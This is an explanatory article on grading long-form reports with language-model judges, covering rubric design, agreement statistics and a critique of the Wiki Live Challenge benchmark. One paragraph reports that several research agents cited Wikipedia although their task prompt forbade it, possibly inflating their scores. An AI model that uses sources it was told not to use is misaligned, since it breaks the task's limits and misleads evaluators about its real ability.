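# Grading long-form writing with language models: criteria taken from people and criteria written by the model

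## What a rubric is and how agreement with human reviewers is measured

Grading long-form writing with language models means prompting a model to judge the quality of a text such as a report, an encyclopedia article or an essay. Developers do this mostly to test other AI systems, especially deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and then write a long report with citations. A tester can check an arithmetic answer against an answer key, or run a computer program to see whether it works, but can't check a report on the economics of offshore wind in either way. Two good reports on that subject may have hardly a sentence in common. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of grading rubrics for language models, counts such reports among the tasks where exact matching and right-or-wrong checks cannot measure quality.

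Expert readers can grade long-form writing, but they are slow and expensive. For *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 70 annotators with master's degrees to grade four reports on each of 50 tasks. The language model they chose as a grader cost about 13 cents a query. At that price, people will tolerate a good deal of imperfection, and the obvious test is whether the model agrees with the readers it replaces. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) treats agreement with people as the foremost test for this reason.

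The model also needs some idea of what a good report is, which someone can spell out or leave the model to decide. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *DEER* that a model given broad instructions may examine only parts of a report, consider only a few of the things a heading covers, or dwell on the superficial ones. To prevent this, they use a long list of specific requirements. Researchers disagree about whether such lists help and who should write them.

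### Judges, criteria and rubrics

An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade or compare texts. An *overall judgement*, which the literature also calls holistic, is a single grade or preference that the judge gives for the whole text when its prompt contains no list of requirements. A *criterion* is one separately scored requirement, for instance that an article attributes opinions to someone instead of stating them as facts. A *rubric* is a set of criteria with a rule for turning the verdicts into a score. Criteria usually sit under broad headings called *dimensions*, such as neutrality or coverage.

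The word "rubric" comes from schools, where it means a teacher's scoring guide. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, borrow three levels of detail from educational assessment. A holistic rubric yields one grade, and an analytic rubric yields a grade for each dimension. An atomic rubric, which most people would call a checklist, consists of yes-or-no propositions, so the judge decides whether the text does something but not how well. Chen and colleagues also want criteria to be independent of one another, which is hard to achieve because one fault can affect several criteria. A report with a muddled structure, for example, will probably lose marks for organisation, readability and logical flow.

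The usual scoring rule is a weighted average. Write c for the judge's verdict on a criterion, from 0 (not met) to 1 (fully met), and w for the criterion's weight. With k criteria,

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ).

Suppose three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and a text meets the first and last. Its score is 7/10, or 0.7. Some rubrics also give faults negative weights. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, subtracts penalties from the points earned and divides the result by the sum of the positive weights, so a fault weighted at −4 would lower this text's score to 0.3.

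A rubric that states no weights still has implicit ones. According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), existing rubric-based judges typically count every criterion equally. A designer who lists ten criteria on style and two on accuracy therefore makes style count five times as much as accuracy, perhaps without meaning to. Alternatively, the judge can read the entire rubric and return a single grade. This takes less compute, but nobody can see afterwards what any one criterion contributed.

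Judges can apply a rubric in three ways. Han and colleagues' judge sees one report at a time and scores it from 1 to 10 on each item. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show their judge a Wikipedia article and a deep research agent's article on the same subject, and it must pick a winner on each criterion, without ties. Du and colleagues combine these two methods. Their judge scores a new report and a fixed *reference text* side by side on every criterion, and the report's final score is relative to the reference. They adopted this method after early trials in which reports graded alone received uniformly high marks.

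When comparing two texts, some models favour whichever one is in a particular position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured this bias in 21 judges by presenting each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first text half the time. The deviation from one half ranged from 0.002 for the least biased model to 0.192 for the most biased.

### Who decides what

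Papers in this field often describe their criteria as coming from people or from a model. That description covers four separate steps: choosing the standard for what counts as good, wording the criteria, setting their weights, and applying the finished rubric to a text. The table classifies four designs by these steps. The only design not yet introduced is *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for which experts wrote a separate rubric for each of 101 tasks. The project took more than 2,800 hours of human labour.

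| Design | Chooses the standard | Words the criteria | Sets the weights | Applies them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki Live Challenge (Wang and colleagues) | Wikipedia's editors | Researchers, from Wikipedia's guidelines | Researchers; every criterion counts once | LLM judge, comparing two articles |
| DEER (Han and colleagues) | Expert panel, from 80 published standards | The same panel, once for all tasks | Researchers; seven dimensions count equally | LLM judge, grading one report |
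| ResearchRubrics (Sharma and colleagues) | Experts, task by task | The same experts | The same experts, from −5 to 5 | LLM judge, grading one report |
| DeepResearch Bench (Du and colleagues) | Researchers, who fix four dimensions | LLM judge, task by task | LLM judge, task by task | LLM judge, beside a reference text |

As the last column shows, a model does the grading in every row. "Human-derived" describes only where the criteria came from. In the bottom row, people picked the four dimensions, and the model writes criteria within them. In *DeepResearchEval* (2026), the model writes the criteria and weights and also adds one to three dimensions of its own for each task.

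Other designs fit neither label because people and models share the work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, started from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports that professionals had written for purposes other than grading. Language models extracted the recurring questions from these reports and turned them into yes-or-no checks. The researchers then set the weights, counting a question that only a minority of reports address twice as heavily as one that most of them address.

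The weight of each criterion, such as conciseness, can also be learned from past human grades instead of being set in advance. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) wrote nine questions by hand about conversations with an AI assistant, and a language model assigned a probability to each possible answer. They then trained a small neural network on people's actual grades to combine these probabilities. Part of the network is specific to each human grader, so it predicts the grade a particular person would give.

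If scores from an expert's rubric match readers' judgments better than scores from a model's rubric, the cause might be the choice of standard, the wording or the weights. An experiment that changes all three at once cannot isolate the cause.

### Measuring agreement, with an example

Suppose four systems, A to D, write one report for each of three tasks. Two human reviewers and an LLM judge grade all twelve reports from 1 to 10. The numbers below are invented.

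| Grader | Task 1 (A, B, C, D) | Task 2 (A, B, C, D) | Task 3 (A, B, C, D) | Average (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 8, 6, 5, 4 | 7, 8, 4, 5 | 9, 4, 6, 3 | 8, 6, 5, 4 |
| Reviewer 2 | 9, 4, 6, 5 | 8, 7, 4, 5 | 7, 4, 8, 2 | 8, 5, 6, 4 |
| LLM judge | 8, 9, 7, 4 | 9, 8, 6, 5 | 10, 7, 5, 6 | 9, 8, 6, 5 |

*Pairwise agreement* is the share of comparisons in which two graders prefer the same text. Four reports on a task make six pairs, so the three tasks have 18 pairs. The judge and Reviewer 1 prefer the same report in 13 of them, or 72%. The two reviewers agree with each other in 14, or 78%, which is called the *human agreement level*.

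*Pearson correlation* measures how closely two sets of grades follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Over the twelve reports, it is 0.72 between the judge and Reviewer 1, and 0.80 between the two reviewers. *Spearman correlation* uses ranks instead of grades, so only the order counts. For n texts without ties, it equals 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. On Task 1, the judge's order of the four reports matches Reviewer 1's except that A and B are swapped. Those two reports are each one rank off, so D is 2 and the Spearman correlation is 0.8. On the other two tasks, it is 0.6 and 0.4.

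None of these measures shows that the judge grades higher than the reviewers. Its grades average 7, against 5.75 for each reviewer, but adding three points to every grade it gives would leave the correlations unchanged. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports the average size of the error alongside the correlations. It also reports agreement on pass or fail, because a judge can rank the answers well and still set the pass mark in the wrong place.

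Two further measures do change when one grader is more generous than another. *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if grades were assigned to texts at random. For numerical grades, disagreement is the squared difference between two grades. The mean squared difference is 1.5 between the reviewers' grades for the same report and about 7.7 between two grades drawn at random from the pool, so alpha is 0.81. For the judge and Reviewer 1, alpha is only 0.55. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) prefers alpha to the correlations partly because it can handle missing grades and different kinds of scale.

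The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the texts, rather than from differences between graders or noise. In the form that penalises differences in generosity, it is 0.81 for the two reviewers and 0.60 for the judge with Reviewer 1. The ICC can be calculated for a single grader or for the average of several, and the average nearly always has a higher ICC because individual quirks cancel out. Averaging our two reviewers raises it from 0.81 to 0.90, so a paper that reports an ICC should say which version it used.

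Researchers also use alpha and the ICC to measure whether several LLM judges agree with each other, or whether one judge gives the same verdicts on repeated runs. Neither is evidence of agreement with people. In Norman and colleagues' study of 21 models, two reproduced their verdicts almost perfectly on repeated runs but also had the largest position biases.

### Three ways to misread the numbers

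A judge that knows A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats D could always pick the earlier letter without reading the reports. In the invented data, this judge agrees with Reviewer 1 on 15 of the 18 pairs (83%), more often than Reviewer 2 does and much more often than the LLM judge that read every report. Its average agreement with the two reviewers is 78%, the same as the human agreement level.

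*Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could take. Chance agreement is calculated from how often each grader gives each verdict. If the verdict is whether the usual winner won, the lazy judge has a kappa of 0, the two reviewers have 0.37, and the LLM judge has −0.15, slightly worse than chance. Reviewer 1 recorded three upsets, and Reviewer 2 confirmed two of them. The LLM judge found none of the three and reported two others.

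Real rubrics often produce lopsided verdicts. RubricAtlas includes criteria that describe a specific failing, such as offering an industry average where the analysis calls for named competitors, and these seldom apply. Two LLM judges agreed on 99.0% of over 25,000 such decisions, but Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.39. The kappa is low because two judges who say "no" nearly every time will match about 98% of the time by chance. Correcting for chance also lowers the figures for human judges. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports 82.7% human agreement but an alpha of 0.478.

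Norman and colleagues report that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. The best judge had raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. But the raw figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, and much of the gap probably comes from that difference. If the three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and correcting 0.849 for chance would lower it only to about 0.77.

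Correlations between system averages can also mislead. In the last column of the invented table, the judge's averages for the four systems are 9, 8, 6 and 5, and Reviewer 1's are 8, 6, 5 and 4. Their Pearson correlation is 0.96 and their Spearman correlation is 1, even though this judge missed every upset, because averaging over tasks hides its mistakes. Four points are also very few. A random ranking of four systems has a 1 in 24 chance of being correct, and a Pearson correlation over four points must exceed 0.95 to be significant in a conventional test.

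In DeepResearch Bench, a language model given a plain grading prompt produced scores for four agents that had a correlation of 0.989 with the experts' average scores. With the same prompt, it agreed with the experts on only 58.9% of individual pairs of reports, where chance agreement is about 50%. The overall correlation cannot distinguish a good grading method from a mediocre one here, because both score close to the maximum.

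Well before LLM judges existed, research on automatic metrics found that agreement with human ratings depends on what is compared. In *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018), only one correlation between a metric and human ratings was significant when whole systems were compared. For single sentences, all the correlations were significant but low. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) reports that high correlations usually reflect large gaps between the systems. For systems with close scores, the correlation between human judgements and ROUGE-1, a metric that counts shared words, falls almost to zero.

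Average scores matter to someone who only wants to rank systems, but agreement between rankings is hard to estimate precisely with few systems. Even with ten agents, the rankings from the two judges in RubricAtlas had a Kendall's tau (another rank correlation) of 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.96.

A judge's agreement with people should be compared with how often people agree with each other, which varies a great deal. Pairs of experts preferred the same report 79% of the time in Han and colleagues' study and 68% of the time in Du and colleagues', so a judge that agreed with experts 75% of the time would be below the human level in the first study and above it in the second. Comparing judges with human agreement can also make fewer of them look adequate. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges passed a correlation threshold of 0.80, but only 27 still looked like a human grader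 when the standard was the kappa between people.

A judge that exceeds the human agreement level is not necessarily better than a person. The average of three experts' scores is less noisy than any one expert's scores, so it is easier for a judge to agree with that average than for two experts to agree with each other. A fair comparison holds out one expert at a time and tests both that expert and the judge against the rest.

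Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared model grades with human grades on 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had graded separately. The grades from the largest model tested as a judge correlated with the experts' average grades at 0.55 and with the crowdworkers' at 0.04. One expert's grades correlated with those of the other two at 0.76. One crowdworker's grades correlated with those of the other four at 0.62, so the crowdworkers were not grading at random. But they were grading something different from what the experts were grading, and the experts' grades predicted theirs no better than the model's did.

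The experts graded in two rounds and saw each other's first scores before the second, which presumably brought their scores closer together. The study covers only one dataset and one family of models, and it leaves open which panel was right. It does show that a claim such as "agrees with humans at 0.55" is incomplete without a description of who those humans were.

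## Thirty-nine criteria taken from Wikipedia's rules for Good Articles

If a judge's agreement with people depends on which people it is compared with, a designer might start with Wikipedia's volunteer editors, who have already argued at length about good writing and written down their conclusions. They give *Good Article* status to articles that pass a review against six published criteria. In 2026, Wikipedia's good articles page counted 56,119 good and featured articles and lists. About 44,000 of these were Good Articles, and the rest had featured status, which is a higher grade.

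Wiki Live Challenge (Wang and colleagues, February 2026) expands these criteria into a list of 39. Its judge uses the list to compare agents' articles with Wikipedia's own.

### The case for a borrowed standard

A model that writes its own grading criteria may choose faults that it can easily detect, or virtues that its own prose has, and the scores would not reveal this. Wikipedia's editors wrote their rules for their own use, so any biases in those rules did not come from the grading model. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of earlier benchmarks, and warn that criteria defined by a language model may lead to results that human experts would not expect.

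The editors have also tested their rules harder than a benchmark designer can, because people on opposite sides of a dispute have to share one article and both sides look for loopholes. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024), a study of how language models apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy, describes articles going through many rewrites while editors debate what neutrality means. The resulting rules are subtler than an instruction to be balanced. They forbid stating opinions as facts, which anyone writing a rubric from scratch would remember to penalise, but they also forbid presenting an uncontested fact as somebody's opinion and treating a tiny minority's view as equal to the view of nearly everyone else.

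Wikipedia's rules also have practical advantages. They are public, so a reader who doubts a verdict can look up the guideline and dispute it. The same criteria apply to an article about an ant and one about a battle, which makes scores easier to compare across topics than if every task had its own list. Adding a task takes no expert time, whereas every new task in ResearchRubrics needs its own expert-written rubric. Wikipedia also supplies examples, since a reviewer has found that every Good Article meets the rules.

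Some of the rules happen to target faults that language models have. The Wikipedia editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) complained most often that model text breaches the policies on neutrality, verifiability and original research. Its tone is often too positive or promotional. Editors have long called the words that cause this "peacock terms", and they keep a list of them.

A rubric captures only part of how editors use these rules. *Seeing Like an AI* cites Reagle's observation that Wikipedians understand neutrality less as an end result than as a process. One editor objects, another answers, and the text changes. An LLM judge given two finished articles can assess only the end result.

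### How Wikipedia's reviewers apply the six criteria

Reviewers may judge a Wikipedia article only by the good article criteria: it must be well written, verifiable, broad in coverage, neutral, stable (with no continuing edit war) and, if possible, illustrated. Anyone with an account can review an article unless they have contributed significantly to it, and according to Wikipedia's reviewing guide they need not know anything about the subject. The reviewer reads the whole article, checks the text against some of its sources (the rule of thumb is a tenth of them, with a suggested minimum of five), and posts a list of problems. Articles very rarely pass immediately. In most cases the reviewer puts the article on hold, commonly for about a week, while the nominator fixes these problems.

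Wang and colleagues are generous in calling these articles "expert-level", because a Good Article has satisfied one careful volunteer, who may have been new to the subject. But much of the rubric can be applied without expertise. A non-expert can notice that an article calls its subject "iconic" or never explains why the subject matters.

More importantly, a Good Article review tests an article against a threshold, so two articles on the same subject could both pass. An article has to meet all the criteria that apply to it, so elegant prose cannot make up for bias. Wiki Live Challenge instead compares articles on each criterion and lets a win on one offset a loss on another. It also gives considerable weight to small faults of wording, whereas Wikipedia's good article reviewing guide advises reviewers to correct minor faults themselves instead of listing them. The guide describes "checklist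 reviewing", or marking criteria as passed or failed without explaining why, as a common mistake. The benchmark avoids this mistake because its judge has to give a brief reason for every verdict.

### From six criteria to thirty-nine

Wang and colleagues dropped stability and illustration, which mean little for a newly generated text, and moved verifiability to separate checks of facts and citations. The original criteria give each of the three remaining dimensions only a few lines, so the researchers added detail from Wikipedia's guideline pages on lead sections (introductions), words to watch, verifiability, summary style and neutral point of view.

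| Group | Criteria | Share of score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-written: clarity | 3 | 8% | Minimise unexplained jargon |
| Well-written: lead section | 7 | 18% | The lead should stand on its own as an overview |
| Well-written: words to watch | 11 | 28% | Avoid puffery such as "legendary" or "cutting-edge" |
| Neutral | 10 | 26% | "Avoid stating opinions as facts" |
| Broad in its coverage | 8 | 21% | "It addresses the main aspects of the topic" |

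The eleven criteria on words to watch include contentious labels ("cult"), vague attributions ("some people say"), editorialising ("interestingly"), loaded synonyms for "said" ("admit"), euphemisms ("passed away") and clichés ("tip of the iceberg"). The original Good Article criteria treat words to watch as one of five style topics, but in the rubric they count for more than either neutrality or coverage. This is probably because the guidance on words to watch is divided into many short categories, each of which became a criterion. None of the 39 criteria covers correct spelling and grammar, although the original criteria name both. Language models seldom misspell words, so including such a criterion would probably have given the agents a few easy points.

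Two of the criteria on the lead forbid, in almost the same words, significant information that the rest of the article does not cover, so an article with this fault can be penalised twice. Two of the eight coverage criteria are also about the lead, so nine of the 39 verdicts depend on it. Only two coverage criteria directly concern missing material, while three penalise irrelevant or excessive material. An agent can therefore do well on coverage without finding much information. Gemini-2.5-pro Deep Research won about 60% of its coverage verdicts, although its articles contained only 31% of the facts in Wikipedia's, according to the benchmark's separate fact check.

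Wang and colleagues introduced these faults when they selected, worded and weighted the criteria, so the faults don't weaken the case for Wikipedia's standard. They are also easy to repair, because the researchers print the full list and anyone can merge the duplicates and count again.

### One hundred articles and a forced choice

Wang and colleagues collected only articles that editors had created between 1 March and 1 December 2025, because an agent whose underlying model saw the human article in training would have an unfair advantage. Of these articles, 304 had already become Good Articles. They excluded simple lists, ranked the rest by number of reference links and depth of structure, and kept 100 across 15 subject categories.

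This selection makes the human articles harder to beat. Agents' articles are compared with the best-referenced and most elaborately structured third of the new Good Articles, so one that loses might still pass a Good Article review. That is reasonable for a benchmark meant to be difficult, but it makes a low score weak evidence about how an agent compares with ordinary Wikipedia articles, most of which are not Good Articles.

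The judge, Google's Gemini-2.5-pro, receives the agent's article, the human article and all the criteria in one category in a single prompt. An agent's score is the percentage of criteria on which its article beats the human one, so 50 means the two are even. Batching the criteria keeps the cost down to about 13 cents per article, or roughly $145 for all 42,900 verdicts on eleven systems. But the judge may decide up to 21 criteria in one reply, and an early impression of which article is better could influence the later verdicts.

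Ties are banned because a judge that could call them might avoid hard decisions, as Du and colleagues' judge did when it graded each report on its own. Grading articles one at a time can also produce scores that are too low. In *Hierarchical Memory Organization for Wikipedia Generation* (2025), Prometheus-2, a small model built for evaluation, gave human-written Wikipedia articles low scores for interest, organisation and focus. The researchers had scraped these articles with the markup, tables and lists left in, and they suspect that the formatting hurt the scores. In Wiki Live Challenge, the human article usually wins, but the model, criteria and formatting were all different, so it is impossible to tell which of them explains the contrast.

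### The scores and what the weights do to them

The table gives each system's percentage of wins against the human articles. The last column is recalculated from the published averages so that the three dimensions count equally. LangChain is an open-source agent framework that can run on different models.

| System | Well-written (21) | Neutral (10) | Broad (8) | Published total | Dimensions equal |
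|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro Deep Research | 60.81 | 46.10 | 67.12 | 58.33 | 58.01 |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 50.95 | 54.20 | 59.88 | 53.62 | 55.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro Deep Research | 30.10 | 26.10 | 59.88 | 35.18 | 38.69 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 28.43 | 24.90 | 45.75 | 31.08 | 33.03 |
| Grok Deep Search | 27.52 | 24.30 | 35.75 | 28.38 | 29.19 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 26.79 | 20.40 | 37.63 | 27.38 | 28.27 |
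| Qwen-3-max Deep Research | 18.29 | 27.70 | 40.00 | 25.15 | 28.66 |
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 18.76 | 19.40 | 27.25 | 20.67 | 21.80 |
| Doubao Deep Research | 16.00 | 16.10 | 31.13 | 19.13 | 21.08 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 10.90 | 11.60 | 30.25 | 15.05 | 17.58 |
| Deep Researcher | 1.90 | 1.90 | 3.75 | 2.28 | 2.52 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that current agents still fall substantially short of human authors. The writing scores support this for nine of the eleven systems. The top two won more than half of their verdicts, so if the judge is right, they wrote slightly better than the humans by Wikipedia's rules. Those two fell short of the humans on the fact checks, and Gemini-3-pro also did on neutrality.

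The published total is the plain average over all 39 criteria, so it equals

total = (21 × well-written + 10 × neutral + 8 × broad) / 39.

Prose therefore carries 21/39 of the weight, or 54%. This weighting puts Perplexity ahead of Qwen, with a total of (21 × 26.79 + 10 × 20.40 + 8 × 37.63) / 39, or about 27.4, against about 25.2. But Perplexity scores higher than Qwen only on prose, and lower on neutrality and coverage. If each dimension counted for a third, Qwen would lead by 28.66 to 28.27.

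No other pair changes places, so the ranking is fairly robust to the choice of weighting. The gap between Perplexity and Qwen is small under either weighting, and the published scores have no margins of error. Ranking the systems by their weakest dimension would have a larger effect, and would be closer to Wikipedia's practice, since a Good Article has to meet every criterion that applies to it. LangChain with GPT-5 would then come first with 50.95 and Gemini-3-pro second with 46.10, and Perplexity would be back ahead of Qwen.

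In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) criticise flat averages more generally. Their benchmark draws its criteria from the contents of Wikipedia articles rather than from Wikipedia's rules, and arranges them in a tree whose main branches are directions of research. Their breadth score weights each branch equally, so a branch with many criteria cannot dominate. They also varied the settings of their scoring formula and found that the ranking of agents stayed stable. A similar test would be useful for Wiki Live Challenge, where a topic's weight can depend on the length of its guideline page.

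The writing scores may also reflect some copying. The task prompt forbade agents to use Wikipedia, but several did so anyway. Gemini-3-pro cited the page that the judge would use for comparison in 23% of its statements, Perplexity in 34%, and LangChain with GPT-5 in 0.09%. Wang and colleagues removed these statements before measuring coverage of Wikipedia's facts, but they describe no similar correction for the writing scores. An agent that has read the human article has seen how an experienced editor organised the subject and what the editor put in the lead. How much this helped is unclear. Perplexity had the largest share of these statements and still finished sixth, so access to the page doesn't guarantee a high score. But Gemini-3-pro leads LangChain with GPT-5 by less than five points, and a modest benefit could account for that.

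Results are also only partly comparable across topics, although comparability is one of the main reasons to use a fixed rubric. The average agent won 16.6% of verdicts in history and 56.2% in philosophy and religion. Agents did better on subjects whose Wikipedia pages attract more readers, and Wang and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are easier to research on the web. The human-written articles they competed against may also differ in quality. To test whether this affects the ranking, the researchers compared each system with the category average and looked for changes between categories. They found no significant change for any system except Deep Researcher, which did badly everywhere. This is encouraging, but the categories contain fewer than seven articles on average, so the test could easily miss a real difference.

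### How well the judge matched human annotators

To check the judge, Wang and colleagues sampled ten pairs of articles and had people decide all 39 criteria for each pair, which gave 390 verdicts. Gemini-2.5-pro matched 83.59% of them and GPT-5 matched 80.67%. The weakest of the six candidates, a Qwen model that the researchers ran themselves, matched 72.31%.

The baseline for these figures is the agreement a judge would reach by always choosing the human article. Averaged over the eleven systems, the agents won 28.75% of the verdicts in the full benchmark, so the human article won about 71%. If the annotators preferred the human article equally often in the ten sampled pairs, a judge that always chose it would agree with them about 71% of the time. Wang and colleagues give no such baseline, and this estimate is rough because the 71% comes from the judge's verdicts, not the annotators', and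 the sampled pairs may differ from the rest. The baseline would be about 98% if Deep Researcher had written all ten generated articles, and about 42% if Gemini-3-pro had written them.

On this estimate, the best candidate is clearly better than a judge that never reads the articles, but the weakest is only barely better. If Gemini-2.5-pro and the annotators each chose the human article 71% of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.71² + 0.29², or 59%, of the verdicts. Cohen's kappa for the model would then be about 0.60, which is respectable but less impressive than its raw agreement of 83.59% suggests.

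The effective sample is also smaller than 390 verdicts, because verdicts on the same pair concern the same two texts and so are not independent. If they were independent, the 95% margin of error around 83.59% would be about 4 points in each direction. If verdicts on the same pair had a correlation of only 0.1, the 390 verdicts would carry as much information as 390 / (1 + 38 × 0.1), or about 81, independent ones, and the margin would be about 8 points. The lower end would then be near 76%, still above the estimated baseline.

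Wang and colleagues chose Gemini-2.5-pro as the judge because it did best on these same verdicts. It beat GPT-5 by about eleven verdicts, but the best of six candidates on a small sample has usually had some luck, so its figure would probably be slightly lower on a new sample. The choice matters because the judge's verdicts later put one Gemini agent first and another third. The judge never compared agents with each other, but if it favors the style of its own model family, it would presumably also prefer that style to a human author's. Such a bias can't be the whole explanation for the ranking, since an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 came second. A complete second run with GPT-5 as the judge would do much to settle the question, and would cost about $140 at the published price.

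The annotators were five people with PhD-level education, paid $10 an hour. The researchers mention no experience of reviewing for Wikipedia, so the validation measured whether the judge reads Wikipedia's rules as educated outsiders do. Anyone with a Wikipedia account may review, but an experienced editor knows how the community usually resolves borderline cases, which the text of a guideline doesn't always reveal. *Seeing Like an AI* notes that, in theory, a model with the neutrality guidelines in its prompt should be able to apply them. However, *LLMs in Wikipedia* cites earlier work in which language models were limited in their ability to detect breaches of neutrality as a community expert would. Testing whether the judge in Wiki Live Challenge has the same limitation would require verdicts from experienced editors.

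The paper also does not report how often two annotators agreed, so the judge's agreement with people cannot be compared with people's agreement with each other. Ten pairs and 39 criteria make exactly 390 verdicts, so the comparison uses one human answer per question. Ten verdicts per criterion are too few to show which criteria the judge can be trusted on.

### Criteria that neither article can break

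Some of the 39 criteria do not apply to most articles. One advises against phrases such as "survived by his wife and two sons", which are unlikely to appear in an article about a parasitic ant. Another discourages titles that combine alternative names, such as "Derry/Londonderry". A third concerns religious and other beliefs and how they developed. Word lists can also fail to match anything in an article. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide for researchers who study neutrality, mentions a keyword-based study in which 60% of English Wikipedia's articles on US politics contained none of the keywords.

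A Wikipedia reviewer would skip such a criterion, but the judge has to name a winner. Deep Researcher won 1.90% of its neutrality verdicts, or 19 out of 1,000, and 100 of those 1,000 were on the criterion about combined titles. If the judge had chosen at random whenever neither title broke the rule, Deep Researcher should have won about 50 of those 100. It won at most 19. So the judge seems to have strongly favoured the human article when a criterion gave it no reason to choose.

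The most likely cause is the judge's general impression of the articles. Wang and colleagues found by manual review that Deep Researcher's reports were often incomplete, and a judge deciding ten criteria in one reply may keep awarding points to the better article. Position bias is another possibility, since the researchers randomised the order of the articles for the annotators but don't describe doing so for the judge.

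When a criterion applies to neither article, the judge's choice on it is really a judgement of the articles overall. This can change scores considerably. If five of the 39 criteria don't apply and an agent wins 30% of the other 34, its expected score is (34 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.5) / 39, or 32.6%, when the judge chooses at random on those five. It is 26.2% when the judge gives all five to the human article. Having to choose on such criteria could also have inflated the agreement with the annotators, who had to pick a winner each time too. Two readers who both favour the better article will agree about "survived by" even if neither has found the phrase in either article.

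The surplus criteria are the same for every agent, so they distort the distance from parity more than they distort the agents' ranking. A simple fix could be to give the judge a "does not apply" option and average the score over the remaining criteria.

### Sourcing, balance and house style

One criterion requires the lead to be "carefully sourced as appropriate". The annotators could not have judged this, because the researchers had removed all references and citation marks from the articles so that people would focus on the writing alone. This affects the validation only slightly, since the criterion accounts for ten of the 390 verdicts, and without it the judge's agreement would be between 83.2% and 85.8%. The criterion would fit better in the benchmark's citation checks.

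Balance is harder to judge because it depends on what the sources contain. The rubric, following Wikipedia, requires an article to give each aspect of its subject weight "proportional to its treatment in the body of reliable, published material". Someone who has read only two articles on a volcano cannot tell whether either does this. The judge's training data may include some of the literature, although the benchmark deliberately favours new articles, some of them on obscure subjects. The judge can also use the human article as a guide to what matters, which is sensible if the editors got the balance right. But an agent that weighs the evidence differently then loses even if its balance is right.

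Even a perfect verdict on each article would miss bias in the choice of subjects. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* recommends assessing balance across whole topic areas as well as within articles. Editors could write fair articles about the misdeeds of one side in a conflict and none about the other's. Missing this bias matters less when grading agents than when assessing Wikipedia, because the benchmark assigns the agents' subjects.

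The same guide's warning about style applies more directly. Models trained on editors' past corrections to detect breaches of neutrality generally work well on Wikipedia. Without further evaluation, however, they are probably unsuitable for comparing Wikipedia with other sources, because they may pick up differences in style rather than tone. Gemini-2.5-pro, a general-purpose model, has no such training, but Wiki Live Challenge does compare Wikipedia articles with texts from elsewhere, and many of its criteria describe Wikipedia's house style. For example, an agent loses points for writing "recently" or "the company revealed", which most newspapers would tolerate.

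The objection is weak for this benchmark because the assignment is to write a Wikipedia article, which makes house style part of the task. The agents also apparently received the criteria beforehand, since the people collecting the articles had a standard reply to requests for clarification, telling the agent to follow "the criteria I provide". The objection is harder to answer for other things that people ask deep research agents to write. It makes sense for a market analysis to describe prices as they stand "currently", and a report for a minister may be useless without a recommendation, which an encyclopedia article should not contain. Wikipedia's rules allow comparison across subjects because they assume a single kind of text, so a designer who wants to grade other kinds has to find another community's standard for each or get the criteria from somewhere else.

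## Criteria that the judging model writes for each task

A language model can write grading criteria for a report as soon as it has read the assignment. These criteria take little effort to produce, and they can fit a market analysis or a briefing for a minister as easily as an encyclopedia article. Du and colleagues built one such method, RACE, for DeepResearch Bench in June 2025, and developers of deep research agents were still reporting RACE scores in September 2026. *WritingBench*, from March 2025, applies the same idea to writing requests ranging from patents to song lyrics.

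### Why a fixed list may not be enough

A list that has to fit every task can't include what a particular report needs. With a general criterion such as "It addresses the main aspects of the topic", one of the Wikipedia criteria, the judge has to work out what those aspects are while grading. Du and colleagues' prompt for generating criteria includes an example in which a user asks how remote work affects commercial property in large American cities and where to invest. The example criteria require vacancy rates, rents and valuations across offices, shops and industrial buildings, as well as differences between cities. A report that discussed only offices might pass a general test of coverage, but it would lose points under these criteria. Anyone can also read a task's criteria before grading starts and notice what is missing.

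Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025) add in *WritingBench* that fixed criteria overlook the style, format and length that a user asks for. Fixed criteria also cannot check whether the writer properly used documents supplied with the request, such as a company's accounts.

Experts could write criteria this specific, but not for every request. Du and colleagues found 44,019 requests suitable for deep research among 96,147 queries to a single chatbot. ResearchRubrics took about 28 hours a task, and at that pace, writing rubrics for all of these requests would occupy about 600 experts for a year. Using a model instead, at RACE's 13 cents a query, would cost under $6,000. Experts can still write the criteria for a benchmark of a hundred tasks, so this argument matters most to developers who want to grade answers to real requests, or thousands of examples for training.

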